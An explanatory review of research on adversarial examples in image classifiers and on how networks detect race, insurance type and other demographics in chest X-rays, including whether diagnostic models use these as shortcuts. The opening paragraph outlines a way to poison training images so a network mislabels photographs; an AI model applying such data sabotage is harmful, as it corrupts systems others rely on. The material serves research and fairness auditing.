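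The experiment also suggests a way to sabotage training data that a person would not detect by checking every image and label. An attacker could alter every training image towards the next category on the list but keep the correct label, so that pictures of cats, for example, are altered towards deer but still labelled "cat". Nakkiran argues that the network would then connect the invisible features of deer with the label "cat". He calculates from the original figures that it would label 43.7% of ordinary photographs as the previous category on the list.

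### How common are the two kinds?

Crawford and colleagues developed a way to estimate how many adversarial examples exploit features and how many are bugs. They attack one network, then give the original and altered images to four others trained the same way from different random starting weights. They measure how far the four networks' average output shifts and divide this by the typical difference between their outputs for natural images from the two categories. A score near 1 means the outputs shift about as much as they would between, say, a real cat and a real deer. A score near 0 means the attack affects only the network it targets, so the example is a bug.

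For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the mix depended on the size of the change. When the attack could move each colour value by at most 1/255, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. This share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the weakest attacks succeeded mostly through bugs, but they failed on two thirds of the images. At 8/255 the attack almost always worked, and almost always by changing features that the other networks also used.

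The test assumes that networks trained the same way learn the same features. If only one network learned a real feature, an attack on that feature would look like a bug. The cut-off of 0.1 is also somewhat arbitrary, since scores fall along a continuous range. But a separate check supports the distinction. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, as they had the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples at 16/255 kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the right label 86% of the time, which suggests they depend on a very precise arrangement of pixels.

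The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64% to 28% at the smallest limit. However, attackers needed no larger a change to manipulate features than in an ordinary network, whereas an adversarially trained network required a change about four times as large. A developer who used sharpness-aware minimisation and saw fewer successful weak attacks might wrongly conclude that the network no longer relied on invisible features.

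Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation that depends more on how networks store features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Each feature then slightly activates others. This interference is normally small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that the effects add up. On this view, adversarial changes look like noise because they combine many features that are unrelated except for sharing neurons.

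In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real network, but they found indirect signs of it in a ResNet-18. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into separate features, they found that a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as ordinary images did. This fits their explanation but doesn't show how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition. Their explanation is also compatible with the main experiment, in which networks learned from seemingly mislabelled images. They suggest this is possible because the attack contains a mixture of useful signals.

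### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different design and different training images. This is called transfer, and it would be unlikely if every adversarial example exploited a quirk of a single network. Transfer is easy to explain in the example with 10,000 pixels. Any classifier trained on such images will learn to add up the same pixels, so moving them all against the label will fool all of these classifiers.

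Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that real networks behave similarly. They attacked a ResNet-50 to make a set of seemingly mislabelled images, then trained networks of five designs on it. The better a design learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that design. Nakkiran's examples fit this pattern, since they hardly transfer and networks learn almost nothing useful from them.

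How well adversarial examples transfer between networks also depends on what the networks were trained to do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training, which uses labels, with three methods that don't: matching altered versions of the same photograph, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

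Li and colleagues also trained networks with each method on CIFAR-10 images built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal activity. They compared its accuracy with that of a classifier built the same way from ordinary images. It kept at least 79% of that accuracy under every training method when the images had only robust features, but as little as 31% when they had only non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training rather than "real" features.

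That conclusion relies on a strict standard for what counts as a real feature. A faint pattern can be a good clue that a photograph shows a cat but be of little use for filling in a missing patch, so a network trained only to fill in patches is unlikely to learn it. Still, the results show that the data alone does not determine which invisible features a network will use. Finding those features would require examining the particular network, or at least others trained in the same way.

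### Can a data set exclude them?

If non-robust features come from the data, one might hope to remove them before training. Ilyas and colleagues tried this in their other main experiment. Since nobody can list the features to remove, they used a robust network to choose which ones to keep:

1. They produced a robust network by adversarial training on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked another image at random as a starting point.
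3. They adjusted the pixels of the starting image until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the training image.
4. They gave the result the training image's label.
5. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks.

The starting image is random, so whatever remains of it should be unrelated to the label, and only the features that the robust network uses should still predict it. As a control, the researchers built a second data set the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, without an attack and under attacks with two distance limits.

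| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on "robust" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made ordinary training produce a much more robust network, which is good evidence that the data contributes to the problem. But this network was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with limits on each colour value and found a larger gap. With a limit of 3/255, the network trained on robust images was 42.2% accurate, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training. With a limit of 8/255, it was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6%.

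One possible reason is that the robust images contain only robust features but don't prevent bugs. Crawford and colleagues checked this with their ensemble test. At 8/255, less than 10% of the successful attacks on the network trained on robust images scored below 0.1, so bugs cannot explain most of the gap. The attacks mostly manipulated features that other networks trained on the same images had also learned. The researchers then used this network to build another "robust" data set, and its images looked much more like the control images than like the first robust set. Non-robust features had come back, even though the data set was supposed to exclude them.

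Crawford and colleagues think this happens because robust features can consist of many useful non-robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, likewise found that robust and non-robust features respond to entangled patterns. A cat's ear, for instance, might be a robust feature as a whole, but its edges and fur contain many fine patterns that also predict "cat". An image that keeps the ear keeps some of those patterns, and a network can learn them separately in ordinary training. If so, choosing which visible things to leave in the pictures isn't enough to remove non-robust features from a data set. Adversarial training instead penalises the network for relying on fragile patterns wherever they occur.

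### Are non-robust features shortcuts?

If a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but fails or misleads where the model is used, non-robust features are often not shortcuts. They predict the labels of ordinary test photographs, which is why the network trained on seemingly mislabelled images did so well. They are shortcuts if the term covers features that small adversarial changes can disrupt, or features a human would not use. But if nobody attacks the model and it keeps seeing the same kind of images, avoiding these features could just make it less accurate.

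Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features can also mislead networks on unaltered photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained, or robust, one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The robust network was right and the ordinary one wrong on 4.3% of them, while the reverse was true on 10.0%. When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network correctly classified up to 32% of the photographs that only it had got wrong.

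Some of that recovery would happen anyway, because the researchers selected photographs that the network had misclassified, and any change could only raise its accuracy from zero. Cropping the photographs by 2% moved about a third of them out of the group and brought a slightly larger number in, which suggests that many were borderline cases. Still, the comparison suggests that, on ordinary photographs, whatever the robust network gives up helps more often than it hurts.

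Whether adversarial training raises or lowers accuracy can depend on the test images. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on their five medical data sets, using both normal test images and versions altered with changes such as blur, noise, different contrast and compression. On normal images, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. On the altered images, it raised accuracy by 8 to 33 points on every data set except the chest X-rays. The table shows results for two of the data sets.

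| Images | Training | Normal test images | Altered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

These alterations are not attacks, and some resemble what could happen if a hospital changed its equipment or compressed its files. However, Mouton and colleagues did not test images from other hospitals, and their images were only 32 by 32 pixels. They also did not try training on blurred or noisy images, which might have closed some of the gap.

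The same invisible feature could therefore be a valuable signal in one hospital and a shortcut in another. A pathologist can't tell which it is by looking at the slides, but may well know whether the laboratory is about to replace its scanner. A developer can use that information without knowing what the feature is.

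## How do networks read a patient's race from a chest X-ray?

Nobody has fully answered this question. Researchers have ruled out several simple explanations and found a few partial ones, including differences in how staff take the images. Much of the evidence comes from Gichoya and colleagues, who tested many possible sources of the signal. The rest comes from later studies of what they could not explain.

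### What the networks can do

The study used three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston; CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital; and one from Emory University's hospital in Atlanta. Together they contain about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. Black patients made up 17% of the patients in the Boston collection, 5% in Stanford's and 47% in Emory's. The researchers trained standard networks on some of the patients in each collection, then tested them on other patients from the same collection and on the other two collections. The table gives the AUC for Black patients.

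| Training images | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Stanford | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Emory | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The networks did almost as well at outside hospitals as at their own. The lowest AUCs on chest X-rays, about 0.91, were for Asian patients at Emory, from networks trained on images from elsewhere. Networks could also tell Black from White patients in other kinds of images. The AUC was 0.96 for chest CT scans, which combine many X-rays into cross-sections of the body, and 0.87 and 0.90 for CT scans from two outside sources. It was around 0.9 for X-rays of the neck and hand, and 0.81 for mammograms.

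The label was the race that patients reported. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category, and point out that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. The feature the networks detect could still be anatomical, but it could also be a trace of patients' living conditions or of how hospitals treat them. The study left out Hispanic patients, whom the data sets recorded inconsistently, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans.

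The main text reports no test of radiologists on the same task, only a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among them that it is almost impossible. The later test by Yang and colleagues supports that belief, but it included only three radiologists, who had no practice at the task.

### Explanations that doctors could name

Gichoya and colleagues first tested differences between patients that doctors already knew about. On average, for example, Black patients have denser bones and higher rates of some diseases. If one of these differences explained the result, a simple model given only that fact about each patient should predict race nearly as well as the networks did, but none of the simple models came close.

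| Information the model used | Source of the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the hospital had recorded body-mass index | Stanford | 0.52 |
| Body-mass index | Stanford | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | Stanford | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Disease labels | Boston | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Emory | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |

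These figures probably understate how much the same characteristics could reveal about a patient's race in an image. Body-mass index is a single number based on height and weight, whereas an X-ray also shows how fat and muscle are distributed. The disease labels cover only 14 broad categories, one of which is "no finding".

The researchers therefore also held a factor roughly constant and tested whether the networks could still predict race. Within separate bands of body-mass index, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. On X-rays labelled "no finding", it was 0.95 for Black patients, about the same as on all X-rays. It also barely differed between men and women or between age groups. Banerjee and colleagues included age because the stress of discrimination and worse health care might leave traces that build up over a lifetime. If the networks used such traces, they should have predicted race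 more accurately in older patients.

To test whether networks rely on bone density, the researchers lowered every pixel brighter than 60% of the maximum to 60%, which removes differences in brightness within the densest areas. A network trained on these images reached 0.96 for Black patients in Boston, compared with 0.94 for a network of the same design trained on the original images. So networks do not need the brightness of bone to predict race. Lowering the brightness does not erase the shape of a rib, though, and Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check how much bone was left in the images.

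When the researchers trained a network on Boston images with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. The paper lists this figure in a table but doesn't discuss it in the main text. Taken alone, it suggests that much of the signal comes from disease, which is hard to reconcile with the results on X-rays labelled "no finding". But balancing a data set often means discarding images, so the AUC may have been lower because the network had fewer images to learn from.

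An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues also got a much lower figure, an AUC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79) for predicting race from 1,296 chest X-rays at another institution. Gichoya and colleagues suggest this was because Jabbour's team first trained its network on the Boston and Stanford images, then adjusted only the final layers on the new ones. That would have limited the network to features it had already learned for other purposes, whereas the networks in the 2022 study could learn features specifically for race. Neither team tested its networks on the other's data, so the disagreement is unresolved.

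### Filtering, shrinking and cutting up the images

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the part of the image that carries information about race by filtering the Boston X-rays to various degrees and training a new network on each version. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that form the broad areas of light and dark to fine ones that form edges and grain. A low-pass filter keeps only the coarse patterns, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter keeps only the fine ones.

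The networks still predicted race well with the low-pass filter until the images were badly blurred, and they tolerated even stronger filtering with the high-pass filter. They predicted race well even from images that contained no recognisable anatomy, which the researchers, including the radiologists among them, could not identify as X-rays.

Shrinking the images had a similar effect. The AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 by 160 pixels. It fell at lower resolutions, but even at 4 by 4 pixels, which reduces the whole chest to 16 grey squares, it was still better than chance.

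The researchers also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. When they blacked out any one square and trained a network on the rest, the AUC for separating White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91. The small markers that radiographers often place in a corner of the image therefore can't be the only source of information about race. The researchers then trained networks on one square at a time. Banerjee and colleagues give these AUCs, arranged by the square's position in the image.

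| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that a network could usually do almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. By these figures, that is roughly true of the top row but not of the others, so the signal is spread out unevenly.

In all these tests, the researchers trained a new network on each altered version of the images. The results show where information about race is available, but not which information the original networks used. A network trained on whole X-rays may not use the fine grain at all, even though another network can predict race from it alone.

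In other tests, the researchers altered only the images given to an already trained network. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. But networks often do badly on kinds of image that were missing from their training data, so these drops don't show how much of the signal the noise or blur destroyed. The researchers also used heat maps to find the areas that most influenced a network's prediction. When they covered those areas, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. The earlier version of the study had reported more than 0.86 for this test, so the highlighted areas may matter more than it first seemed.

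### Why removing one clue changes so little

It is tempting to conclude that if the AUC barely falls when researchers remove something, the network hardly needed it. A simple model shows why this can be wrong. Suppose that a network's scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread, and that the averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a network combines several independent clues in the best way, the values of d² for the separate clues add up. This makes d² a convenient measure of the total evidence.

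An AUC of 0.98 requires a d² of about 8.4. Body-mass index, with an AUC of 0.55, has a d² of about 0.03, so it would take roughly 270 independent clues of that strength to reach 0.98. This is the same effect as in the example of the 10,000 weak pixels. The signal may come from many slight differences, each nearly useless alone, rather than from a single carrier.

If researchers remove half of the evidence, the AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.93. If they remove three quarters, it is still 0.85. Real scores don't follow the model exactly. Real clues also overlap, which would make the fall even smaller. So when the AUC stays high after researchers remove a possible carrier, they can conclude that other carriers exist, but not that the one they removed was unimportant.

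### Counting grey pixels

Race was still predictable from tiny, blurred images, so the overall mix of light and dark may carry some of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. They took 298,827 X-rays from Indiana, Emory, Minnesota and the Boston data set, and calculated what percentage of each image's pixels had each of 255 shades of grey. These percentages contain no information about where the pixels were, so no anatomy is left.

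A model made of many small decision trees distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. On average, X-rays of Black patients had more pixels in a range of dark greys and fewer in a range of light greys. The light range partly corresponds to bone, but tissues overlap in an X-ray, so a shade of grey does not correspond to a single tissue.

The AUC of 0.77 comes from pooling all the hospitals, and it probably overstates how much the shades reveal about patients. At individual sites, the same kinds of model scored between 0.58 and 0.73. The AUC was 0.60 for Boston alone and 0.66 for all the other sites together, but 0.77 when they were combined. Burns and colleagues observe that results generally improved with more data. Another possible reason for the increase is that the model learned to recognise the Boston images. About 18% of those showed Black patients, compared with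 about 40% of the rest, so a model that could only distinguish Boston images from the others would reach an AUC of about 0.63. The Boston images also came in a ready-made format, whereas the researchers converted the others themselves, which could easily have changed the mix of greys.

Even the best result at a single site accounts for little of the networks' performance. Under the bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.73 corresponds to about 9% of the evidence needed to reach 0.98, and an AUC of 0.58 to about 1%.

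Burns and colleagues thought the counts might reflect body build, since a larger body blocks more of the X-rays. But they could not predict patients' body-mass category from the same counts. They predicted sex somewhat better, with an AUC of about 0.75.

### How staff take the images

For a chest X-ray, a patient may stand with their back to the X-ray tube, lie in bed facing it, or turn sideways. The position often depends on how ill the patient is, and it changes the image. For example, the heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front. Machines also differ in the voltage and exposure they use, and in how their software adjusts the image. If any of these factors differ on average between racial groups, a network can use them to help predict race.

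Gichoya and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the main explanation. Their networks worked at other hospitals, so they could not have depended only on the habits of one. The researchers add that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged all their patients in the same locations and with the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Networks trained on images from one type of machine also did well. When the researchers tested networks on photographs of X-rays instead of the original digital files, they could still predict race, though less accurately.

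The networks' success at other hospitals is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rules out only imaging habits peculiar to one hospital. All three collections came from large American teaching hospitals, which may share habits. If Black patients are more likely than White patients to be X-rayed in bed at all of them, a network trained in Boston can use that difference to predict race in Atlanta. The assumption marked by "presumably" is also uncertain, because two patients in the same building can still have their X-rays taken differently.

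Lotter (2024) tested the assumption directly in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports Lotter's finding that technical settings such as the view contribute a lot to race prediction, and for this reason leaves X-rays taken from the side out of its own experiments. Lotter also found that correcting for such factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, in which a model wrongly labels sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. This gives hospitals a practical reason to look at how they take images, whether or not their diagnostic models use race itself.

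The view alone cannot explain an AUC of 0.98. When a clue has only two values, such as standing or in bed, its AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of each group with a given value. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other were X-rayed in bed, the AUC would be 0.6. An AUC of 0.98 would require a difference of 96 percentage points. But the view is only one of many settings, and combining small differences in several of them can produce a higher AUC.

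Burns and colleagues provide the best evidence that these settings are not the whole explanation. They used only Emory images made with one model of X-ray machine, at the same voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. A network that saw the full images still separated Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. Since 0.99 is so close to the maximum, the test could have missed a moderate contribution from voltage or exposure. The restricted images still included two frontal views, with the beam entering from the front or the back, so the result doesn't contradict Lotter's.

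The AI system by Shen and colleagues also pointed to how the images were taken, but a study of heart scans described by King's College London gives a clearer example. A network in that study could predict race even though the heart itself showed few visible differences. It used areas outside the heart, including the fat under the skin, and flaws in the image such as blur from movement. The chest X-ray signal may also combine features of the patient's body with features of the scan.

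### Insurance leaves a trace too

Networks can predict social categories other than race from a chest X-ray. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish patients with private insurance from those on Medicaid or Medicare, the two main American public schemes. Medicaid mostly covers people with low incomes, and Medicare mostly covers people aged 65 and over. The researchers used only frontal X-rays of patients under 65 that showed no disease and no medical devices, which left 36,255 images from Boston and 6,261 from Stanford.

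The best network reached an AUC of 0.70 on the Boston images and 0.68 on the Stanford ones. Two other designs scored between 0.61 and 0.67. When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, all three fell to about 0.5, the level expected by chance.

The networks cannot be predicting insurance type mainly from race, although the two are related. In the Boston training set, 44% of images of White patients came from people with private insurance, compared with 27% of images of Black patients. But when Chen and colleagues trained and tested only on White patients, the best network still scored 0.70 in Boston and 0.65 at Stanford. A model that used only age, race and sex scored at most 0.59.

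Age is harder to dismiss because the researchers sorted patients into three broad groups, the youngest of which ran from 1 to 39. If the simple model used only these groups, a network could have outperformed it by estimating age more precisely from the image. Health may also play a part. People under 65 usually qualify for Medicare through a disability or kidney failure, so an X-ray without any of the listed diseases doesn't mean the patient was healthy.

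The insurance signal was spread across the image much as the race signal was. Chen and colleagues tested one of the three designs, which had an AUC of 0.67 on whole images. When they blacked out each of nine squares in turn, the AUC never fell below 0.65. When they left only one square visible, it ranged from 0.59 for the bottom right to 0.64 for the top left. As with race, the upper chest was more informative than the base.

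Insurance type is not a physical trait, so the signal must come from something associated with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care gradually change the body. They think differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain everything, since the best results came from Boston, where all the images are from one hospital. However, the Boston data set also had almost six times as many images. They accept that differences in position, exposure or calibration within a hospital could still contribute. If these bodily and imaging differences can reveal insurance type, they could also reveal race, which is associated with income, health and access to care in the United States. In that case, part of the race signal would come from how people live and how hospitals treat them.

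### What would narrow it down

The known carriers fall far short of an AUC of 0.98. In the bell-curve model, age, sex, disease and build (AUC 0.65) supply about 4% of the evidence needed, and the mix of greys at the best single site supplies about 9%. Together these would reach an AUC of only about 0.77 even if they were independent, which they probably aren't. Lotter's technical settings may add more, but the mix of greys may already include part of their contribution. Most of the signal therefore has no description that a radiologist could use, although a radiographer could name and check some of the technical settings.

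The existing tests mostly fix one or two factors at a time in images that hospitals took for other reasons. Burns and colleagues suggest planning a study in advance, using one machine with the same configuration and protocol for every scan and controlling for body-mass index and disease. If race became much harder to predict, the unexplained signal would come largely from how hospitals take images or which patients they image. If it didn't, anatomy would be the more likely source. They also suggest repeating the pixel counts on CT scans, where researchers can separate tissues, such as skin, that overlap in an ordinary X-ray.

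## Do diagnostic models use hidden demographic signals as shortcuts?

Some diagnostic models probably use hidden demographic signals as shortcuts, but the evidence is better for age and sex than for race. A network encodes an attribute if its internal representation contains information about it, and relies on the attribute if it uses that information to make its prediction. A diagnostic network can encode race without relying on it, in which case race is not a shortcut.

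Training encourages a model to rely on race whenever race helps to predict the label. According to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 41% of the Stanford X-rays of White patients are labelled "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), compared with 33% of those of Black patients. In the Boston collection, the figures are 27% and 16%. A network that recognised race could therefore lower its loss by giving Black patients lower scores for effusion. It would then miss more of the Black patients who have it.

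### Who gets missed

Concern about reliance grew after Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that diagnostic networks miss disease more often in some groups than in others. They trained networks on about 700,000 chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One label, "no finding", means that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. They measured

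underdiagnosis rate = diseased X-rays classified as "no finding" ÷ all diseased X-rays

In the Boston collection, the rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and people on Medicaid. It was higher for Hispanic women than for White women. The Stanford and NIH collections did not include data on race. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford collection, but men and people over 80 had the highest rates in the NIH collection.

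The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Random errors would have increased both, so the networks seem to predict "healthy" too readily for these groups. They may do this because they recognise the group, but there are other possible explanations. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels may reflect doctors' own tendency to miss disease in some patients. The groups also differ in age and in how common each disease is.

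*Algorithmic encoding* tested whether differences in age and disease rates contributed to the racial gap in missed disease. It set each network's cut-off so that 20% of all X-rays showing disease were wrongly classified as "no finding". At Stanford, the rate was 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients. In Boston, it was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. When the test X-rays were resampled to give the racial groups similar ages and disease rates, the gap disappeared at Stanford and shrank to 21% against 20% in Boston.

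Age could plausibly explain why the network missed more disease in Black patients. Black patients in the Stanford data were five to eight years younger on average than the other groups, and the network's scores for younger patients tended towards "no finding". The network could therefore have produced this disparity without using race.

Resampling did not remove the gap for pleural effusion. At Stanford, the network detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. The gap is in the direction one would expect if the network relied on race, but differences in label quality could also produce it.

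### Finding race inside a diagnostic network

Researchers usually test whether a diagnostic network encodes race by freezing the network, removing its final layer and training a new one to predict race from the same internal features. Gichoya and colleagues did this and concluded that diagnostic networks risk using race.

*Algorithmic encoding* shows that a positive result means little. It runs the test on four networks, including one trained without X-rays and one not trained at all.

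| Frozen network | AUC for Black patients, Stanford |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67 |

The features of a network trained on photographs preserve enough of the image for a new layer to detect race. The network cannot have learned to recognise race as an aid to diagnosis.

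A network can encode race without relying on it. Suppose its final layer receives two numbers, a and b, and adds them to get an effusion score, because effusion raises both. In X-rays of Black patients, a is higher by 1 and b is lower by 1. A new layer given the same numbers can predict race from a − b, but the two shifts cancel in a + b, so they don't change the effusion score. The new layer's success therefore doesn't show whether the original layer relies on race.

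The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, to see how disease and race are arranged in the features. When they trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, disease showed up mainly in the second direction and race in the third and fourth. They saw no obvious pattern by race in the ordinary diagnostic network, but its effusion scores were still distributed differently for Black and White patients in the resampled data. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they warn that their method could miss weak links.

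The results were worse for a foundation model, a large network that other developers use as a ready-made source of features. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared one with the ordinary diagnostic network. The study tested for differences between the sexes and between each pair of racial groups along the three directions most closely linked to disease. It found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model, against 4 of 12 for the ordinary network. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, diagnostic models built on the foundation model were also 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting effusion in Black patients than their average across groups.

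The network with more demographic information in its disease-related features also had larger gaps in performance. But this comparison involves only two networks, and they differ in many other ways, so it is not clear that the encoding caused the gaps. For example, most of the foundation model's X-rays came from India, and its owners did not let outside developers adjust its weights.

### Turning the encoding up and down

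A better test changes the encoding and leaves the rest of the training alone. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this in four steps:

1. They gave a diagnostic network a second output that predicts an attribute, such as race, from the same internal features.
2. They controlled how the second output affected those features during training. A positive setting made the features carry more information about the attribute, and a negative setting made them carry less.
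3. They trained 125 networks, using 25 settings with five random starts each.
4. They checked whether the networks that encoded the attribute more strongly also had more unequal error rates.

If a network encodes the attribute but doesn't use it, changing the encoding should have no consistent effect on fairness.

Brown and colleagues first tried the method on age and pleural effusion, where they could control how strongly the two were linked. In the original NIH data, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than those without. Models that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22. When the researchers dropped X-rays to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they dropped X-rays to even out the ages, the correlation was no longer significant.

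How much information about age a network encoded was a poor predictor of its fairness. Among networks whose features predicted age with an average error of about nine years, performance differed per decade of patients' age by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the data with the wide age gap.

The researchers then tested race, using Stanford X-rays of Black and White patients and networks that detect an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.469). Some were fairer than the original network and just as accurate, so the original's accuracy did not depend on whatever made it less fair. This is the most direct evidence that a chest X-ray model can use race as a shortcut.

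The 0.469 figure describes how consistently unfairness rises across the networks as they encode more information about race. It does not mean that race affects 47% of diagnoses, and Brown and colleagues say that their method does not measure how strong a shortcut is. The method also cannot separate race from features that accompany it, such as body build or how staff took the image. Training a network to discard information about race may make it discard signs of these features too, and one of them could be the real source of the unfairness.

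Brown and colleagues define "shortcut" in their own way, as an effect of a demographic attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its accuracy. A shortcut of this kind won't necessarily fail at a new hospital.

The last example is a model that classifies skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne much more often in older patients. These findings suggest an age shortcut, but changing how strongly the model encoded age had no clear effect on fairness (a correlation of 0.18, which was not significant). Other possible explanations include acne looking different in older people and the model having seen too few examples of acne in that group.

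### Shortcut or real biology?

Age and sex are harder to judge as shortcuts than race because they can affect disease directly. Glaucoma becomes much more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If a model loses accuracy when age information is removed, it may have been rating every older-looking eye as more likely to have glaucoma, or the signs of glaucoma may resemble the signs of age so closely that some of them were removed too.

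Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, developed a test to separate these explanations. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, x. To find the direction that represents age, Sharma subtracted the average list for patients under 60 from the average for those aged 60 or over, then scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction d, one can erase it from an image's features with

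x − (x · d)d

where x · d measures how far the image lies along the age direction. Sharma did the same for sex, then trained a simple classifier to detect disease from what was left. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model and diagnostic task, by between 0.008 and 0.090 AUC.

Sharma then repeated the erasure on matched pairs, each containing a patient with the disease and a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differed by no more than two years. Age and sex barely predict who is ill among these pairs, so a classifier trained on them cannot gain by using either one. If erasure still lowers accuracy, it must be removing signs of the disease itself. Because removing any two directions may lower accuracy somewhat, Sharma also erased directions calculated after randomly reassigning age and sex between patients, as a control. The results are averages over 20 different sets of pairs.

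Matching on age alone removed the loss for pleural effusion and for PAPILA, a small set of retinal photographs. In four other cases, including all three models that detected an enlarged heart, a small loss remained. When Sharma matched on sex as well, every remaining loss was within 0.001 AUC of the control. PAPILA yielded only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex.

Sharma concludes that all 12 losses are best explained as shortcuts, but the test could easily miss a modest biological overlap. To check the test's sensitivity, Sharma created an artificial overlap by shifting the features of patients with glaucoma half a standard deviation along the age direction. Erasure then lowered the AUC by 0.125 in the full data but by only 0.007 more than the control in matched patients. The classifier had rebuilt most of the erased signal from related features. The test also sometimes showed an overlap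 of up to 0.005 where Sharma had created only a shortcut.

"Shortcut" here means any use of the link between age or sex and disease in the data. In PAPILA, the healthy volunteers happen to be younger than the patients, so a model that learned this link could do badly in a clinic where most healthy visitors are also old. But if older patients are at greater risk where a model is used, relying on age may help, even though it makes errors more likely for healthy older people.

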